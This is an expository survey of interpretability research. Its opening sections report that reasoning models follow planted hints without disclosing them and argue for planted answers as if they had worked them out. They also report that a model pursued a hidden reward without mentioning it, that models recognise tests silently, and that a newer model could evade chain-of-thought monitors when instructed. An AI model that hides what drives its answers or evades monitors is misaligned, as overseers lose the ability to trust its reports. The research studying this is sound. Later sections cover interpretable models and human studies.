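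*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) studied cases where a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong answer planted by a hint but did not mention the hint. When the hint was misleading medical evidence, the planted answer reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning. When the hint only stated an answer, this happened about 72% of the way through. Misleading evidence therefore seems to affect the argument itself, while a stated answer has its effect nearer the end. But the model may also settle on answers late when there is no hint, and the study did not compare timings with and without hints.

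Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model. They take this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. However, if each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but someone reading the one chain of thought behind a real decision would usually find no mention of it. With the other two kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference.

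Some chains of thought are misleading as well as incomplete. Dhoot and colleagues followed an open model, OLMo 3, through its training. After an early stage, it often worked out the right answer, then wrote that the planted answer was different and that it would go with the planted one. After the next stage, which trains a model on preferences between responses, it followed hints less often. But when it did follow one, it tended to argue for the planted answer as if it had worked that answer out itself. The share of followed hints that its chain of thought didn't mention rose from 43% to 57%.

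*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found a related effect by measuring which written steps changed the answer. With a hint, the reasoning still looked like an argument, but far fewer of its steps affected the answer. This happened even when the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

### When the model needs the written steps

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that hint tests make written reasoning look less useful than it is, because following a hint is easy. A model can copy a planted answer in one pass through its layers, without writing anything down. If a task needs more computation than one pass allows, the model has to write out intermediate steps, which people can read.

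To test this, they replaced the planted answer with a calculation. For example, if letters are numbered from A = 0, the hint may be the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which stands for option C. Their Gemini models rarely followed such hints without writing out the calculation.

Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on their 11 models, using only questions that each model could usually answer correctly. For most models, silent use of the hint fell close to chance. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 38 percentage points above chance to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints but almost always disclosed them. The largest exception was a Qwen model, at 17 points above chance, although it was given a different kind of calculation.

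This is good evidence that written reasoning carries information on harder tasks. It doesn't prove that models cannot use the harder hints silently, because having to work through a hint may also make them less inclined to follow it. The boundary between easy and hard varies between models. Most needed to write out steps to use a hint based on multiplying large numbers, but Opus 4.8 barely needed to. Models usually wrote out the steps even when they could work out a hint without writing. Dhoot and colleagues warn that this habit could disappear if developers train models against a system that monitors their reasoning.

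As models improve, they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and can do many more tasks with no written reasoning. OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors when instructed to, but the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Emmons and colleagues' argument still applies to tasks that need more reasoning, but there are fewer of these than for earlier models.

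### Asking a second model about the activations

Another approach is to train a model to put activations into words, so that researchers don't have to rely on what the original model writes. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the second model is a copy of the first with extra training. Researchers record an activation v from the original model and give the oracle a question about it, with a placeholder token for the activation. After the oracle's second layer, they change the placeholder's own activation h to

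h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

This adds v's direction, scaled to the length of h. The oracle then answers the question in words. It learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before the recorded activation.

To test the oracles, the researchers used models trained to give clues to a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the models' input text, so an oracle could not find it by reconstructing that text. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles for the open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, although the models were right more than 80% of the time when asked directly.

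The oracles are therefore wrong more often than right on these difficult tests, and their training does not teach them to express doubt. A wrong answer also does not show that the activation lacks the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in which an oracle fails to put a particular concept into words.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

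A question can also prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking no specific question. Their method uses two copies of the original model. One turns an activation h into a description z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes

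‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this with a sparse autoencoder whose learned dictionary has been replaced by ordinary English. The finished versions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

But a description can help rebuild an activation without being true. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on readable summaries written by Claude. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training compares each reconstruction with only one activation, so a description never has to rule out other accounts of that activation. For a text about Korean royal history, a description that names the wrong king may produce nearly as good a reconstruction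 as one that names the right king.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions' claims about the input text with the text itself. Many were false, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstructions, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

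The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behavior changed. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but hidden instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions mentioned it. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a change in a random direction. This supports the description, but the original behavior depended on small details of the setup and did not recur in the public version of the model.

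The descriptions had a more practical use when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

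Some claims have no such record to check against. On 10 of 16 safety and ability tests, descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognized the test in more than 5% of cases, but on seven of those 10 it never wrote that it had. More realistic prompts tended to lower the measured rate, as expected if the descriptions reflect something real. But nobody can directly observe whether the model recognized a test, and a measured rate of 20% does not mean that the model recognized the test in 20% of cases.

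## Would a simpler model be easier to understand, and as accurate?

Input scores and extracted rules are used to explain a black box after it has been trained. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that people should instead use an interpretable model for such decisions from the start, meaning one simple enough in form for them to follow directly. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead. If it matches on only 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant or patient can't tell whether their case is among them.

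Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't. She compares COMPAS with an equally accurate machine-learned list of three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes.

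The short list of rules has practical advantages too. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms have at least one. Some judges may also not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, whereas anyone who read three rules would notice what they left out.

Rudin's dilemma applies only to explanations that could replace the whole model, not to a true answer to a narrow question, such as whether erasing a copyright tag stops an SVM from detecting a horse.

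### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models concerns pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule learner trained on the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule matched the records because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers decided against using the network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

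In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model of the form

f(x) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve learned for one variable, and each fⱼₖ is a surface learned for a selected pair of variables. Doctors can view every term as a graph, and the graph for asthma showed the lower risk. They could then redraw that term or set it to zero. The model was about as accurate as the opaque methods the team compared it with.

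Deleting asthma from the data before training would have been a worse solution. The model could have learned the same pattern from a related variable, such as inhaler prescriptions, and no graph labeled "asthma" would have shown it. Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, reports that Caruana likewise advises leaving race and other protected characteristics in the data during training, then removing what the model learned from them. He notes that the GDPR's restrictions on using data about race may make this difficult.

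The graph doesn't show why asthma patients survived more often, so doctors had to explain that. But a doctor could see the strange pattern in the graph without already suspecting it, which is harder with a neural network.

### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data whose variables already have a clear meaning. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, using records that included repair notes and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few variables.

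In a more systematic study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 public tables and also found no strict trade-off. But black boxes for tables are also improving. TabPFN, a transformer that *Nature* published in January 2025, beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables with up to 10,000 rows, so an additive model that matched the black boxes of 2020 may not match TabPFN.

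Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that data often allow many models with nearly the same accuracy, and that such a large set is likely to include at least one that people can understand. Error in measuring accuracy makes the set larger still. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the test can't reliably separate two models that differ by one point.

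The argument makes a good simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose an outcome depends on whether an odd number of 20 yes-or-no facts are true ("exclusive or" with more inputs), and every combination is equally common. A rule that leaves out even one of the facts does no better than guessing, so no short rule list will work. Few real outcomes are this hard to simplify, but the only way to find out whether a simple model works for a given data set is to try building one. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try.

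Simpler models are clearly less accurate on images. On the postal digits, the linear SVM made almost three times as many errors as the one with a degree 7 kernel. A single pixel has no fixed meaning, because shifting a digit slightly changes which pixels are dark. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, but argues that engineers can build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. The accuracy gap is even wider for language, because no short list of rules can translate a paragraph or answer an open question.

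*The Secrets of Machine Learning* separates low-stakes uses, such as online advertising, from high-stakes ones, and questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. Its position is convincing for credit and bail decisions, which use tabular data, but much less so for reading X-rays, where the stakes are also high but the data are images.

### Are simple models provably easier to explain?

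Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turned the question into mathematics. They considered models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, and asked how much work a computer needs to answer three questions about a decision:

- Minimum change: can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision?
- Minimum sufficient reason: is there a set of at most k inputs whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever the others are?
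- Counting completions: if some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others give a "yes"?

Suppose a bank gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for no missed payments and 1 for a settled address, and approves a loan at 6 points. It refuses an applicant who has only savings and a settled address, because they total 4 points. Either a steady job or a clean payment record would be enough to reverse the decision. The smallest sufficient reason for the refusal is the lack of a steady job together with the missed payments, because an applicant with both problems can score at most 4 points. Without a steady job, only one of the eight combinations of the other three facts leads to approval.

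Barceló and colleagues compared linear classifiers, networks of ReLU neurons, and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. They also included the easier task of checking a proposed sufficient reason.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
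| Checking a proposed reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows a method that fast for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and #P-complete counting problems are harder than those.

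For a linear classifier, the first two questions are easy because the computer can sort the inputs by how much each one supports the decision. Starting with the most important inputs, it flips them to find the smallest change or fixes them to find the smallest reason. A network's inputs can't be sorted this way because the effect of one can depend on all the others.

But a linear classifier isn't the easiest model for every question. Counting completions is quick for a decision diagram, because the computer can add up the counts from the ends of the branches back to the start. For a linear classifier, it is as hard as counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. With 50 free inputs there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and no known method gives the exact count quickly for every set of weights. The bank's weights are small whole numbers, so a computer can count quickly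 by tracking how many combinations reach each total. A good approximation is also quick for any linear classifier. For networks in general, neither using small whole-number weights nor accepting an approximation makes the counting quick.

Decision diagrams can give explanations that are longer than necessary. The path through a decision tree always gives a sufficient reason for its output, but some of the conditions on that path may be unnecessary, and finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a tree.

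Barceló and colleagues also proved that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, under a further assumption about complexity and with limits on the size of the weights. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) studied statements such as "you would have been refused even if your income had been higher" and again found networks harder to explain in this way than linear classifiers or decision diagrams.

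These results concern how much work a computer must do in the worst case, so they are only indirect evidence about what people find easy to understand. By this standard, linear classifiers as a class are easier to explain than networks, even though, as Lipton pointed out, a compact network may be easier for a person to follow than a very large linear model. Barceló and colleagues do not present their definition as the right one, and they leave out kernel SVMs.

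### Do people make better decisions with a clear model?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 people in four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied, with either two variables or eight, and with its weights either visible or hidden.

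In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what a model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-variable model with hidden weights. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model's estimates were better than theirs.

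The researchers also included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms of a small one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, gave the same results. In both, people did worst with the version that displayed eight weights. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, visible weights made them worse again, but this effect essentially disappeared when a message warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

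The participants were members of the public, and trained loan officers might do better. The finding about mistakes also depends on a few strange apartments. The researchers found those apartments by looking at the model's weights and noticing that the one for bathrooms was large. A readable model therefore helped people find its faults, although it didn't help people who were using it to price apartments.

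Other experiments have tested whether explanations help people predict a black box's decisions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed 32 students examples of a neural network's decisions and asked them to predict new ones before and after seeing explanations. In half of the tests, the students predicted how a decision would change when the input changed. The researchers made sure the explanations did not give away the answers and students could not succeed by guessing the true label.

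Across more than 2,100 responses, two of the five methods showed a clear benefit in at least one setting. LIME raised accuracy on a table of income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Showing the most similar known case raised accuracy on changed inputs by 9.5 points, from 63%. These gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers made 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would appear significant by chance. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them with changed inputs.

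Low faithfulness can't be the only reason for such weak results. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented a time-series classifier so that they knew exactly which part of each graph it used. They highlighted a region that overlapped with this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and asked 200 people to predict the classifier's decisions. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even at 100%, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used.

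An interpretable model provides its own faithful explanation, but people can look at a faithful explanation and still not find the rule the model follows. This weakens one part of the case for interpretable models.

It is less clear whether the form of the explanation matters. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) notes that some earlier studies found linear weights more helpful, while others favored rules. In its own experiments, people were worse at working out how to change an output, as a rejected borrower would need to, than at predicting one. The benefit also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text, but that their value differed considerably between the two tasks.

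### Networks built to be readable

If a task needs a network, engineers can still design one with parts that people recognize. A concept bottleneck model first works out whether the input has certain named properties, then decides from those properties alone:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

Here g is usually a deep network, c is a short list of concepts, and f is a simple linear model. In a bird classifier, c might include "striped chest" and "white throat". If the network misses a striped chest that a user can see, the user can switch that concept on and f will recalculate the answer.

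Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models with 705 people in two studies. Their models combine both families of black box by applying one SVM per concept to the activations of a fixed neural network. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using six concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The researchers chose the emails so that the model was right on eight out of ten.

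People working alone were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer were right 81% of the time, and those who also saw the concepts were right 83% of the time, whether or not they could change the concepts. The difference between 81% and 83% was not statistically significant. But on emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. These figures imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time on the other emails, so the concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes without making them distrust its correct answers.

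The apartment experiments failed to find this benefit. A person can compare "time pressure" with the email in front of them, but has no similar way to check a weight of $350,000 per bathroom. In the second study, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and actively change them. They also suggest that wrongly detected concepts may reduce trust in the model.

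In a concept bottleneck model, people can understand only the step from the concepts to the prediction. The network that detects the concepts, such as whether an email expresses time pressure, is still a black box, and somebody has to choose and label the concepts before training.

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make a network readable without choosing concepts in advance. They trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, with as few as one in a thousand nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person has much less to trace. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally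 well.

Such a network needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. A training run that normally costs $1 million would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, so for now the method is practical for studying small networks but not for building large ones. For language, then, simplicity requires more computation as well as a loss of accuracy.

### Learning from a model nobody can simplify

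Some networks may be worth understanding because they contain knowledge that people lack. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess system, learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its activations, although it had never seen a human game. But strong chess networks can depart from human concepts in their deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level and detected concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones.

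Been Kim of Google DeepMind and her colleagues tried to teach people the part that humans don't already know. In Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked for directions v in AlphaZero's activation space that separate the line of play it chose from weaker lines it considered:

minimize ‖v‖₁, where v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

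Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen line and the weaker line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which keeps most of them at zero. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers tested each direction by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version chose better moves in new positions. They removed the 97.6% of directions that failed this test. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

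Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

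Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one position, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and a long-term advantage.

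Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves without the selected concepts, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers doubt that this explains much, since such players look for unusual ideas all the time, but a comparison group would have been better evidence. The researchers also give only rough summaries of the concepts, and say it isn't clear exactly what unites the positions that illustrate one concept.

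Chess players can use an idea they can't fully state, but scientists may not be satisfied with that. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. He thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Kim's method doesn't transfer easily to science, because science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle and a physicist must also be able to explain a method to other physicists.
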